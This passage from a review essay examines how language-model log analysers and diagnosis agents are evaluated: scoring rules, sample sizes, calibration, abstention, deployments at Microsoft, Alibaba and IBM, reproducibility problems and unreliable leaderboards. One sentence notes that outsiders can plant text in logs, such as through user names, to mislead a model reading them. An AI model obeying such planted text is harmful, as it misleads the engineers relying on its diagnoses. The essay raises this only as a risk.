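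A model's score depends on how researchers count its missing or invalid answers. Henshaw and Karmakar report an overall accuracy of 53.3% for GPT-OSS, or 40 of 75 scenarios, but the model answered only 21 correctly in that run. The other 19 were normal scenarios with no valid answer, which they counted as correct because the model had raised no alarm. Li and colleagues leave invalid answers to plain prompts out of the score. Hadadi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM meets ML*, ask again up to five times at rising temperatures, then record "normal" if there is still no valid answer. Under this rule, the shop's failed checkout would be recorded as normal if the model kept replying in the wrong format.

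### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose two agents are each right about 70% of the time, and researchers test each on its own random sample of n failures. In 95% of such tests, chance alone will put their scores no further apart than

margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / n)

With 90 cases, the margin of error is 13 points, so a five-point lead is almost no evidence that one agent is better than another. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 650 cases, but OpenRCA has only 335 and CTBench has 126 diagnosis tasks.

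Testing both agents on the same failures usually narrows the margin of error, because a hard case tends to be hard for both. Bi and colleagues tested this way, and their results were still close to the calculation. They could distinguish leads of 14 to 24 points from chance, but not a lead of 5.9 points. When they raised the models' reasoning effort, accuracy rose by two to four points in single passes, much less than the 14-point gap between Codex's best and worst passes with Luna.

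Repeating the runs averages out the variation between passes, but it does not make 90 failures more representative of those an engineer will meet in her own system.

### Training, model size, precision and noise

In a September 2026 study, Li and colleagues varied the detector in more ways than most. They compared seven ways of fine-tuning with five ways of prompting, and tried different model sizes and different precisions for the stored weights. They used BGL, HDFS and Thunderbird, and kept the logs in time order. The table shows F1 for ten of the configurations. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, here on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

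| Configuration | BGL | HDFS | Thunderbird | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.476 | 0.576 |
| Instruction with examples | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.449 | 0.598 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.526 | 0.609 |
| Training the final layer only | 0.880 | 0.691 | 0.981 | 0.851 |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| LoRA, 8-bit weights | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
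| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.983 | 0.626 | 0.103 | 0.570 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.984 | 0.795 | 0.979 | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.980 | 0.948 |

The gap between prompting and good fine-tuning is far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues report one figure per configuration and no spread, so the differences among the top configurations could be chance. The fine-tuned detectors score nearly the same on Thunderbird, where even training only the final layer reaches 0.981.

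Model size mattered on some logs and not on others. The three sizes of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, did equally well on BGL. On Thunderbird, the smallest caught only 5% of the faults, while the other two caught nearly all of them. Above a certain size, larger models did only slightly better. RoBERTa averaged 0.983, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a much newer and larger model, averaged 0.991.

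Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, left F1 practically unchanged. It also saves memory, since seven billion weights take about 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Li and colleagues report speed only as a score, from 0 for the slowest configuration they tested to 100 for the fastest. LoRA scored 89.6 with 16-bit weights and 95.5 with 8-bit weights, so the lower precision more than halved its delay relative to the fastest configuration. Patel and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters took 4.04 seconds with 4-bit weights instead of 5.06, and its F1 was 0.739 instead of 0.730.

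Li and colleagues corrupted 5%, 15% or 25% of the data by disturbing the structure of the logs, altering their meaning or making labels wrong. The LoRA detector's F1 stayed high throughout and fell least under the structural changes. Their robustness score measures only how little F1 changes, so step-by-step prompting got a perfect 100 despite a poor F1 of 0.61.

### New versions, new wording and new systems

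Hadadi and colleagues cite a finding that developers change 25% to 40% of logging statements at some point. Ma and colleagues are among those who argue that language models handle such changes better than older detectors.

Hadadi and colleagues tested FlexLog, which averages the predictions of a fine-tuned Mistral model and several simple classifiers. They trained detectors on logs from version 2 of Hadoop and Spark, tested them on logs from version 3, and removed every test sequence that also occurred in training. LightAD uses only simple classifiers such as decision trees. The table shows F1 scores, with the training version listed first.

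| Detector | Hadoop 2 → 2 | Hadoop 2 → 3 | Spark 2 → 2 | Spark 2 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexLog | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.892 |
| LightAD | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.829 |
| CNN | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.935 | 0.840 |
| NeuralLog | 0.992 | 0.948 | 0.777 | 0.834 |
| DeepLog | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.475 | 0.122 |

The Hadoop upgrade made little difference to the best detectors, but the Spark upgrade lowered the scores of most of them. On Spark, FlexLog and the CNN each lost about nine points, and LightAD lost 14. Over the two upgrades, FlexLog averaged 0.928 and the CNN 0.910, a statistically significant difference. FlexLog also trained on only about a third as many distinct labelled sequences as the other detectors.

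On types of attack absent from the training data, FlexLog scored 0.704, the CNN 0.685 and LightAD 0.677, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers reworded up to 30% of the templates in another set of logs, FlexLog averaged 0.963 and LightAD 0.944. Many of these changes were tiny, such as inserting the word "so" into a long message. Replacing the shop's "Waited 1900 ms for a database connection" with "Pool wait 1900 ms" would be a harder test.

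The advocates are therefore right about detectors like DeepLog. The advantage over simple classifiers trained on plenty of labelled faults is small, and an operator may care more about needing fewer labels. FlexLog also includes such classifiers, so its results do not show how well the language model would perform alone.

Models that rely on a prompt alone have a mixed record. *Evaluating Language Models For Threat Detection in IoT Security Logs* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Hadadi's group, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3 still performed well when researchers altered the logs. Models prompted without examples got much worse after minor structural changes, as did traditional detectors. But in the test of FAME on BGL, commercial models with 96 examples in the prompt caught nearly every fault, although most of the faulty lines had new templates.

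Models have even more trouble with logs from a different system. According to *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026), nearly all published models do well on one type of log and fail on new sources. *Generality Is Not Enough* (2025) suggests a reason by distinguishing messages that mean much the same on every system from messages specific to one. A model can interpret "payments timed out" anywhere, but it needs local information to know that a limit of five connections is too low for a particular shop.

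Outsiders can also put their own text into a log, for example through a user name or a web address, and that text can mislead a model that reads it.

### Stated confidence and declining to answer

An engineer could work with an unreliable agent if its confidence scores showed which answers were likely to be wrong. For that, the scores have to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

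There is little evidence from operations, and it is not encouraging. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnosis system for Kubernetes whose prototype asked the model for a confidence score. The scores were uncalibrated and changed between runs of the same scenario, so the developers replaced them with a label that a program calculates. The label depends on how many tool calls succeeded and whether runbooks, similar past incidents or other stored files contributed to the prompt. It is repeatable, but it measures how much evidence the agent gathered. In the shop, the label could be high for a wrong diagnosis if every tool call succeeded and the prompt included a report on last spring's database shortage.

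Abstention, or declining to answer, looks slightly more promising in tests on general questions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) covers four reasoning models on four sets of questions. As its title indicates, a model's stated confidence follows its commitment to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. But in all sixteen pairings of model and question set, the models declined more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right.

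How much this helps depends on how much more often the agent withholds wrong diagnoses than right ones. Suppose an agent is right about 40 of 100 incidents. If it withholds half of its wrong diagnoses and a fifth of its right ones, it gives 32 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the incidents it answers rises from 40% to 52%, but the engineer loses eight correct diagnoses.

Bi and colleagues tested mABC, an agent that can declare a cause undetermined, on operations data. With GPT-6 Luna, it did so in 42 cases, mostly those with few or no traces, and ranked a true cause first in 10 of the 47 it answered (21%). With Claude Haiku 5.5, it answered 85 cases and ranked a true cause first in 18 (also 21%), so answering far fewer cases did not make the answers more accurate. This is only a rough check because it compares two different models using a weak agent, and a better agent might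 choose more wisely which cases to answer.

Most benchmarks give agents no reason to decline. *I-CALM* (2026) cites work showing that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. OpenRCA, for example, gives zero for a wrong answer and would give zero for none, so an agent always does at least as well by guessing. A score could instead give one point for a right answer, subtract c points for a wrong one and leave an abstention at zero. An agent that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

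p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong repair costs the shop three times what a right diagnosis saves, c is 3 and the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The engineer would first have to check how often the agent is right when it reports 75% confidence, using incidents whose causes she knows.

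## Reports from organisations that use these systems

The shop's engineer would need past incidents with known causes to check an agent's confidence. Large companies have thousands of them, along with the engineers who made the repairs. Unlike most benchmarks, their reports therefore cover unplanned failures and include the opinions of people who have to act on the answers.

Outsiders cannot repeat the tests in these reports because the incident records are confidential. The people who describe a system have usually built it, and companies have little reason to publish accounts of systems they dropped. Few reports compare engineers who have the tool with engineers who do not. The reports below come from Microsoft, Alibaba and IBM. Those from Microsoft and Alibaba date from 2023 and cover models far weaker than today's, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest.

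### Suggestions from incident tickets at Microsoft

An incident at Microsoft starts with a ticket that has a title and a short summary. In *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could suggest the cause from that text alone, without logs. In one ticket, a customer could not attach a virtual machine to a workspace because the connection timed out. The true cause was that the product did not support attaching a private machine to a public workspace. For a ticket like "Checkout returns an error page", the model could only suggest the usual causes of similar past complaints.

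Ahmed and colleagues studied 44,340 incidents from 1,759 services. They fine-tuned four OpenAI models of the GPT-3 generation on 35,820 incidents and tested them on 2,621 later ones. They left out causes that took more than 100 tokens to describe, about a quarter of the total, so the test contains few complicated explanations.

They first scored the suggestions by the number of words and phrases shared with the engineers' descriptions. On one such measure, BLEU-4, the best OpenAI model scored 4.24 out of 100 and RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, scored 4.21. But RoBERTa had produced only 160 different suggestions for the 2,621 incidents. A sentence such as "There is a bug in the code" shares words with many correct explanations but doesn't help an engineer find the cause.

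The researchers then interviewed 25 engineers who had resolved recent incidents. For each OpenAI model, the engineer picked the best of five suggestions and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. The OpenAI models' suggested causes had average ratings of 2.40 to 2.88, compared with 1.56 for RoBERTa. Counting only the highest-rated model for each incident raised the average to 3.52.

These ratings are generous because the engineers already knew the answer. During an incident, an engineer would have five suggestions from one model, or twenty from all four, and would not know which to pick. The ratings show that the list often included a useful suggestion, but they do not measure whether an engineer would have found it in time.

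The engineers also rated how useful language models were for resolving incidents in general. Of 27 ratings, 11 were 4 or 5, eight were 3, and eight were 1 or 2. One engineer was impressed that a model found a cause the team had identified only in its review after the incident. Another worried that a wrong suggestion could make an investigation take longer. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure either effect because the models were not yet in use.

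### RCACopilot and its handlers

*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a second Microsoft system, RCACopilot, which collects evidence before it queries a language model.

In the collection stage, an alert starts a handler, a program that engineers have built for that type of alert. A handler works like a decision tree. Some steps run a query, and some suggest a repair, such as restarting a service. Others widen or narrow the search, such as from a group of servers to one machine. For the shop's checkout alert, a handler could fetch the errors from the gateway and orders, then the number of open database connections. It would find the settings line only if an engineer had included a search for recent edits.

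In one incident, the alert showed only failed connections to a server. The error log showed that a network name could not be found, which did not explain the failure either. The handler also fetched a count of open network sockets, which showed that one process held 14,923 of the 15,276 and that the machine had run out of ports.

In the prediction stage, a language model shortens the collected evidence to about 120 words. A search program then looks for similar past incidents, using

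similarity = 1 / (1 + distance) × e^(−0.3 × days between the incidents)

where distance measures how different the two sets of evidence are. The model receives up to five past incidents with different causes, and picks the one most likely to share its cause with the new incident or answers that the incident is unlike any of them. It also writes an explanation, and engineers review the result.

The formula gives much higher scores to recent incidents. If the gap is counted in days, an identical incident from ten days ago scores 0.05, while a same-day incident at a distance of 1 scores 0.5. This suits the email service Chen and colleagues tested the system on, where about 94% of repeat incidents came within 20 days. For the shop, the formula would practically rule out last spring's report on the database shortage.

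Engineers had labelled 653 incidents from a year of the email service's operation. Chen and colleagues used three-quarters of them as the history and tested on the rest, about 163. With GPT-4, RCACopilot reached a micro-F1 of 0.766, which counts every incident equally, and a macro-F1 of 0.533, which gives a cause that occurred once the same weight as one that occurred 27 times. The gap suggests that the system was much worse at rare causes. New causes were common, since a quarter of the incidents were the first of their category.

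Chen and colleagues do not say whether the test incidents came after the others. If they split the data at random, the history would have included incidents that happened days after the one being diagnosed, which an engineer could not have had at the time.

The comparison with other methods is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 scored 0.026 without past incidents, but it had never seen the team's category names, such as "DispatcherTaskCancelled", and could hardly have guessed them. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which stood in for the approach of Ahmed and colleagues, scored 0.103 after training on about 490 incidents instead of tens of thousands.

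Much of the system's accuracy came from engineers' decisions about what to collect, as a comparison of different model inputs shows. Micro-F1 was 0.379 when the model read only the alert, 0.689 when it read the collected evidence, and 0.766 when that evidence was shortened. Adding the alert and the handler's raw results to the unshortened evidence lowered the score from 0.689 to 0.440.

RCACopilot can also propose a new category for an unfamiliar incident. It labelled one "I/O Bottleneck", and engineers later found that a disk was full. Chen and colleagues consider the label closely aligned with that cause, although an engineer who read only the label would still have had to find the full disk.

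When Chen and colleagues reported on RCACopilot, more than 30 Microsoft teams had used its collection stage, which does not depend on a language model, for over four years. The prediction stage had run for several months, only in the email service. Chen and colleagues say that most engineers who gave feedback were satisfied and that the system saved a significant amount of time, but they give no figures for either claim.

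### RCAgent at Alibaba

*RCAgent* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes Alibaba's agent for diagnosing failed jobs on a platform that processes streams of data. Alibaba wanted to keep its logs in-house rather than send them to OpenAI, so the agent uses Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics processor.

Much of the design compensates for a weak model. When a tool returns long text, the agent receives only the beginning and a short key, which it can pass to another tool that reads the whole text. The data tools accept simple inputs such as a job's identifier. When the researchers let the agent write its own database queries instead, 71% of its actions were invalid, compared with 8% in the normal set-up. A separate log-reading step must copy the lines that support each finding, and a program discards the finding if those lines do not closely match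 the log. This check catches invented evidence but does not detect wrong conclusions drawn from real lines.

The tools also leave out every message below warning level. In the shop's incident, that would remove the settings line, which is marked INFO, so the agent would see only the consequences of the wrong limit.

RCAgent receives the failed jobs that Alibaba's existing rules cannot explain. If it attributes a failure to the platform, it sends the job and its diagnosis to the platform's engineers, who investigate. In the first two weeks of use, experienced engineers rated the diagnoses from 0 (misleading) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). GPT-4 also graded the correctness of the stated causes from 0 to 10. The table compares RCAgent with a basic agent, with XGBoost (a conventional classifier) and with the same model given a single prompt to write a summary. The version with repeated sampling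 generates several final answers and merges them.

| Method | Precision on who was responsible | Correctness, graded by GPT-4 (0–10) | Helpfulness, rated by engineers (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 77.7% | | |
| Single prompt | 77.2% | 3.58 | |
| Basic agent | 73.5% | 2.24 | 1.36 |
| RCAgent | 80.7% | 3.82 | 2.47 |
| RCAgent with repeated sampling | 82.1% | 4.36 | 2.92 |

The engineers clearly preferred RCAgent to the basic agent, but its score of 2.92 is only a little above the middle of the scale. This is the only one of the four reports in which users rated a deployed system against an alternative. RCAgent was about four points better than XGBoost at deciding who was responsible, but XGBoost costs far less to run. Engineers see only the jobs attributed to the platform, so if RCAgent wrongly attributes a fault to the customer, the fault stays hidden until somebody complains.

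GPT-4 scored RCAgent higher in the laboratory (5.47) than in daily use (4.36). The 161 laboratory cases were jobs that the existing rules had already explained, and the reference answers came from those rules, with corrections by engineers. In daily use, RCAgent handled only the jobs that the rules could not explain, which were harder but were also the ones the company needed help with.

### Log triage in IBM's software support

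*Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (Gupta, Bhukar and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest deployment of the four. IBM's customers send in log files with a description of their problem, and support engineers have to find the relevant lines. The tool marks lines that point to a problem but does not name a root cause, because that would require knowledge of each product.

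To limit model calls, the tool merges the files in time order, groups lines by template and picks one line at random from each group. Three fine-tuned copies of BERTOps, a model with only 110 million parameters, process the chosen line. One assigns a type of signal, such as error, latency or plain information, another assigns a category of fault, such as network or memory, and the third extracts details such as error codes. The tool then copies the labels to every line in the group. On a machine without graphics processors, this cut the time for the first two tasks on 170,000 lines from about 100 minutes to 20 seconds, plus half a minute for grouping.

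Copying labels goes wrong when lines with the same template mean different things. In one example, a line ending in "http code=200", the standard code for success, was labelled "error" because of its group. The shop's 502 could be labelled normal if the line chosen from its group recorded a successful checkout. Such cases seem to be rare. On the worst of three data sets, copying gave a different label from reading each line in 62 of 662 cases. Copying was right in 28 of those, reading each line was right in 21, and both were wrong in 13.

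The engineer receives a summary table with the rarest lines at the top, a chart of signals over time, and a graph of which groups of lines seem to cause others. To draw the graph, the tool counts each group's lines per interval and tests whether one group's past counts help to predict another's. The shop's settings line would appear near the top of the table because it occurs only once. But a single occurrence would give this test little data, and an engineer who followed the advice to skip informational lines at first would not see the line.

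In one case, a financial firm sent 425,000 log lines from an application that kept stopping. The tool reduced them to 74 representative lines, 40 of them informational. The graph linked a timeout to a suspended session and a broken connection, which Gupta and colleagues call a plausible explanation. The client was appreciative, but Gupta and colleagues do not report whether this was the true cause.

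They judged correctness by macro-recall on labelled log lines, not by resolved tickets. Macro-recall is the share of lines of each type that the model recognises, averaged over the types. For types of signal, it was 75% to 83% on three applications whose logs had contributed training examples. On a fourth application that the model had not seen, it was 47%, or 66% after training on many more examples. Keyword rules reached 20%. The lower figures are closer to the tool's daily work, because the training data did not include logs from the products it serves. But they may understate its value, since an engineer still sees an error that the tool has mislabelled as a loss of availability.

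In the 15 months between March 2024 and the report, engineers for 70 products used the tool on 2,394 tickets with 2.76 billion log lines. Processing a ticket took 50 minutes on average. Engineers answered an optional survey for 565 tickets and rated the output useful for 47% of them. Gupta and colleagues suggest that unhappy users are more likely to respond, which may be true. But engineers did not answer for about three-quarters of the tickets, so they could have found the tool useful for anywhere from 11% to 87% of all tickets.

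The survey also asked how much time the tool had saved, and the answers total 316 hours. That is 72 minutes for each ticket on which an engineer found the tool useful, although the longest option was "more than 30 minutes". The survey had no option for reporting lost time, yet some users complained that processing had taken hours or returned nothing. Gupta and colleagues also estimate savings of $15,444 a month without showing the calculation. Spread over 15 months, 316 hours is about 21 hours a month, which would value an engineer's time at more than $700 an hour. Even if the tool saved time at the same rate on tickets with no survey response, the figure would be about $170.

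The reasons for the negative answers are more informative. Some experts could find the relevant files just as quickly without the tool. Log collections of tens of gigabytes slowed it down and sometimes crashed it. It worked poorly on hardware and mainframe logs, and structured data embedded in messages caused it to split the lines into far too many groups. These problems would be hard to discover with a public benchmark, where the logs are preselected and of a manageable size.

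### Three questions about readiness

Ma and colleagues warn against treating industrial use as a single scale of maturity. They ask separately whether a method copes with data typical of real operations, whether it runs as part of a team's actual work, and whether the people who receive its answers benefit from them. A test on a company's own incidents does not show that the system fits into anyone's work. Low cost and fast replies show that it is feasible, but not that engineers benefit, and expert ratings do not show that the experts would keep using it. In their review, root-cause analysis has the clearest industrial evidence, while research on parsing and anomaly detection still relies mostly on benchmarks.

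| Report | Representative data | Real workflow | Help to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Tickets from 1,759 services, without logs or long explanations | Not yet in use | Ratings after the incidents were over |
| Chen and colleagues | 653 incidents from one email service | Collection in over 30 teams, prediction in one | Satisfaction reported without numbers |
| Wang and colleagues (RCAgent) | Two weeks of jobs that the rules could not explain | Diagnoses go to the platform's engineers | 2.92 out of 5, against 1.36 for a basic agent |
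| Gupta and colleagues | 2,394 tickets, but accuracy measured on separate labelled lines | In use for 70 products | 47% of answers positive, time saved by users' own estimates |

The evidence is strongest on how these systems fit into people's work and weakest on whether they help users. In all three deployed systems, people decide what to do. RCACopilot suggests repairs, RCAgent passes on a diagnosis, and IBM's tool marks log lines, so none of these reports shows what happens when an agent changes a live system by itself.

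None of them compares repair times with and without the tool either. A company could do this by showing the suggestion for a random half of its incidents. If repairs take 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 60, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of d minutes, each half needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 60² / d²

incidents. For a saving of 15 minutes, that is about 250 in each half, so the email service, with its 653 incidents a year, could finish the experiment in about nine months. Repair times usually include a few very long ones, which would raise the number. The shop, with perhaps one serious incident a month, could never run such a test and would depend on the results of larger companies.

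Outsiders cannot use the companies' data to fill the gap. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, could not release theirs. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark built from written incident reports, each with its timeline, root cause and repair. It can test whether a model identifies the cause, but not how an engineer responds to the suggestion.

That response matters most when the suggestion is wrong. The lowest rating for RCAgent's diagnoses was "misleading", but Wang and colleagues give only averages, so it is unclear how often engineers chose it. The reports also do not record how often engineers followed a wrong suggestion or how long they took to notice the mistake. A company could run the model on all incidents but show its answers to engineers for only a random half. Once the true causes are known, it could compare repair times between the two halves for the incidents the model got wrong.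 The difference would be the repair time added by showing engineers a wrong answer.

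## Reviews of the literature and proposals for a common evaluation

Only a company with its own incidents and engineers can measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does. Everyone else has to judge these systems by published papers. Several groups have tried to work out what those papers show as a whole, but they repeatedly found that papers on the same task use different labels, scores and settings, and that many omit details needed to repeat the test.

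### 145 papers and two old logs

*LLM4Log*, by Ma and colleagues, is the broadest of these reviews. They found 52 papers through a keyword search of 14 software engineering conferences and journals, another 70 by following references and citations, and the last 23 in digital libraries. They excluded papers that analyse only metrics or traces, and papers in which "log" meant something else, such as a logarithm. Some papers cover more than one task, so the 145 papers count as 162 records. The search ended in November 2025, so the review leaves out the diagnosis studies of 2026. Ma and colleagues caution that starting from software engineering venues may have missed some work from industry.

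About two-thirds of the records concern parsing or anomaly detection. Root-cause analysis has a smaller share but has grown quickly. Ma and colleagues suggest that researchers first used language models where these fitted into existing pipelines. Labelled data probably mattered too, since public labels for parsing and detection existed years before OpenRCA.

F1 scores for anomaly detection may not be comparable across papers, although detection should be the easiest task to compare because researchers keep using the same logs and the same score. *LLM4Log* lists 70 studies of anomaly detection, of which 51 used the HDFS log, the BGL log or both, and more than 60 report F1. Ma and colleagues point out that two F1 scores may rest on different definitions of an anomaly, windows, shares of faults, prompts and model versions. A different share of faults is enough to make two scores incomparable,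 as when only one comes from a balanced test set.

For this reason Ma and colleagues do not rank the methods. They call pooled rankings misleading, treat any claim about the best method as exploratory, and limit their conclusions to design patterns that recur across many papers, such as running a small model or a filter before a large model. This limit is sensible, but it means the shop's engineer cannot use the largest review of the field to choose a detector.

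### A wrong diagnosis in the right words

Root-cause studies do not even use the same metric. *LLM4Log* lists 25 studies of root-cause analysis and related diagnosis. Some report exact accuracy, some F1 over fault types, and some whether the true cause is among the model's first few candidates. Five measure word overlap between the model's text and a human-written one.

ROUGE-1, a common measure of word overlap, works like this:

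ROUGE-1 F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the shop's engineer records the cause as "Checkout failed because the payments service ran out of database connections after a settings change", which has 15 words. Two models then give their diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Correct | Words | Shared words | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout failed because the payments service ran out of database connections after a customer surge | no | 15 | 13 | 0.87 |
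| Someone cut the payments pool limit from 50 to 5 | yes | 10 | 2 | 0.16 |

The wrong answer scores more than five times as high as the right one. Most of the reference describes symptoms that both causes would produce, and only its last two words identify the fault. An engineer who believed the wrong answer would check customer traffic instead of the settings file.

Some measures compare meanings instead of words. A language model turns each text into vectors, and the score depends on how close the vectors are. Ma and colleagues prefer such measures for judging generated log messages, because a good message can use different words from the reference. In the shop example, such a measure would probably raise the second diagnosis's score. It might not lower the first one's much, since the two long sentences differ only at the end.

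In Microsoft's early tests on incident tickets, too, vague explanations scored about as well on word overlap as suggestions that engineers rated much higher.

For a system that predicts crashes, Ma and colleagues suggest exact matching on the type of failure and its approximate time, along with a check on the evidence. OpenRCA matches answers in a similar way but does not check the evidence. Matching fixed fields cannot replace every other score, because a system that generates repair steps, for example, has no component name to match. Ma and colleagues attribute the variety of scores to different ideas of what root-cause analysis should deliver, whether an explanation, a location or a repair.

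### Published code that does not run

Beck and colleagues reviewed 29 papers on language-model log parsers and tried to check the reported scores by running the methods again. They reran seven parsers, and the choice depended on which ones they could get to work. Thirteen of the 29 papers (45%) provided no code or other material for repeating the results, and two more linked to repositories that were empty or did not exist. Of the 14 that did provide code, nine had no licence, so a company that wanted to use the code would generally need the owners' permission.

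Four of the 14 projects fell outside the comparison, for example because they only fine-tuned a model. Three others lacked files or steps that parsing required. That left seven, some of which needed repairs.

SelfLog is one of the seven. According to its paper, it looks up similar past log lines in a database and adds new results as it runs, so that it improves with use. The script for measuring accuracy left out this step, and a second script that included it would not run because files and parameters were missing. The code also searched for similar lines by a different method from the one in the paper, with no setting to change this. Beck and colleagues ended up running SelfLog without the database, so their replay did not test the published design.

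LogPrompt, another of the seven, stopped running because of a misspelled variable name, and on some data sets it went into an endless loop. The paper describes three ways of prompting the model but does not make clear which produced its parsing results, and the code could run only one of them. By default, the program sent about 25 log lines at once and did extremely badly, so Beck and colleagues reduced the number to between five and ten. LogPrompt may have scored very low in the replay because the method is poor, or because the version Beck and colleagues pieced together differs from the one its developers tested.

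These problems also occur outside log research. Beck and colleagues cite a study of 750 machine-learning papers from leading security conferences. It found that 59% of the papers provided nothing that would let others repeat the work, and that more than half of the nearly 300 sets of code and data it examined would not run.

The parsing papers also differ in what they measure. Beck and colleagues counted eight kinds of score, and the average paper used about a third of them. Five papers reported parsing accuracy either alone or with grouping accuracy, and these two scores give little information about performance on rare templates. LogHub was used in 25 of the 29 papers, but 14 used the original version, eight used LogHub-2.0 and six used the corrected one, with three papers using two versions, so LogHub scores from different papers may not be comparable.

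### Rankings that change from system to system

Benchmarks for root-cause localisation usually contain several applications and rank methods by their average score over all of them. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, tested whether a lead in such a ranking holds on each application. They ran 16 methods on OpenRCA, RCAEval and the four traffic scenarios of PetShop, which together cover 11 applications or scenarios and 778 failures. The methods are statistical programs, mostly working on metrics, and none uses a language model.

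One method can have a higher average score than another and still do worse on most applications. On RCAEval's first set of failures, RCD beats CausalRCA by 3.0 points on average because it leads by 21.3 points on Sock Shop. CausalRCA leads on the other two applications, by 7.5 points on Online Boutique and 4.8 points on Train Ticket.

Hu and colleagues compared the average lead of one method over another with the standard deviation of that lead across applications. Between CausalRCA and RCD, the average lead is 3.0 points, far below the standard deviation of about 16. BARO leads CIRCA on all three applications, by an average of 14.7 points with a standard deviation of about 8. Across the three benchmarks, they made 23 comparisons between published methods. In 15, the average lead was larger than the standard deviation, and in 14 of these the leading method was ahead on every application or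 scenario. In the other eight, the average lead was smaller than the standard deviation, and in six of these the lead reversed on at least one application or scenario.

This result is partly arithmetic. With only three applications, a lead cannot reverse on any of them if its average is more than about 1.15 times its spread, and with four the limit is 1.5 times. The spread is still worth reporting, because readers can see from it that an average may hide a reversal, but it predicts little about a new system. Hu and colleagues left out one application at a time and ranked the methods on the rest. In 8 of 36 comparisons between methods next to each other in the ranking, the higher-ranked one did worse on the omitted application. These errors were about as common when the lead exceeded the spread (4 of 19) as when it did not (4 of 17). Many of the reversals are also small enough to be chance,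 and only two had confidence intervals that excluded zero.

Rankings of language models can reverse in the same way. In the Cloud-OpsBench results, GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5 by 10 points on Online Boutique and lost to it by 15 on Train Ticket.

Hu and colleagues also examined how each score was produced and found that several comparisons depended on details missing from the papers. The table gives the difference in how often two methods ranked the right service first. A positive number means the method named first did better.

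| What differed | Application | Comparison | Lead in one set-up | Lead in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced or raw table of metrics | Sock Shop | CIRCA against RCD | +31.5 | −9.6 |
| Reduced or raw table of metrics | Train Ticket | CIRCA against RCD | +24.0 | −9.1 |
| Duplicated column left in or removed | Online Boutique | CausalRCA against CIRCA | +18.4 | −5.6 |
| First or second release of the data | Sock Shop | BARO against CIRCA | +14.4 | −71.1 |
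| All failures or only those with a valid answer | Train Ticket | CIRCA against TraceRCA | +1.1 | −11.3 |

The first two rows come from a choice between files. For Sock Shop and Train Ticket, RCAEval provides two tables of metrics for each failure, a raw one and a much smaller one. Its documentation matches the smaller table, but the program that runs the methods read the raw one. A researcher who trusted the documentation would reach the opposite conclusions about CIRCA and RCD from one who ran the program, and both would have apparently solid statistics.

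The duplicated column is harder to notice because it doesn't cause a crash. In 50 of the 125 Online Boutique tables, one column heading appeared twice, which made CIRCA fail. Instead of reporting an error, CIRCA returned the services in column order, and the scoring program treated this as an ordinary ranking. After an update to a software library it relies on, CausalRCA also returned the services in column order in all 30 cases that Hu and colleagues used to check it. Comparing a method's ranking with the order of the input columns can reveal this kind of failure.

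In the second release, BARO's top-one score on Sock Shop dropped from 84.8% to 6.7%. The new tables include disk metrics, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 81 of the 90 failures, whatever the real fault was. The right service was still among its top three candidates in 96% of the failures, so a top-three score would have hidden almost all of the drop.

The last row affects a published figure. RCAEval reports that TraceRCA ranked the right service first in 66% of the Train Ticket failures, but this excludes the 17 of 90 cases in which the program itself failed. Over all 90, the figure is 53%.

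Simple methods sometimes outperform published ones. On PetShop, a program included with the benchmark that ranks services by correlation averaged 64%, while the best published method averaged 45%. A ranking of only published methods would not show this.

Hu and colleagues checked 23 papers on microservice diagnosis to see whether readers could find such problems themselves. All 17 papers that tested more than one system gave a score for each, so readers can see on which systems a method loses its lead. But none of the 21 papers whose released files they could reach included every method's answer to every failure. Without those answers, readers cannot compare two methods failure by failure or count how often a method returned nothing. The 23 papers are a convenience sample, and one person did the checking.

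### Attempts at a shared test

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to cover the whole field with one benchmark, *LogEval*. They tested 18 language models on four tasks, with 4,000 log entries and 15 prompts in English and Chinese for each task. They rotated the prompts so that no model would benefit from one lucky wording.

| Task in LogEval | What the model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Turns a line into a template | Parsing accuracy, edit distance |
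| Anomaly detection | Labels a line normal or abnormal | Accuracy, F1 |
| Fault diagnosis | Picks a fault type from a list in the prompt | Accuracy, F1 |
| Summarisation | Summarises 20 lines | ROUGE-1, accuracy by similarity |

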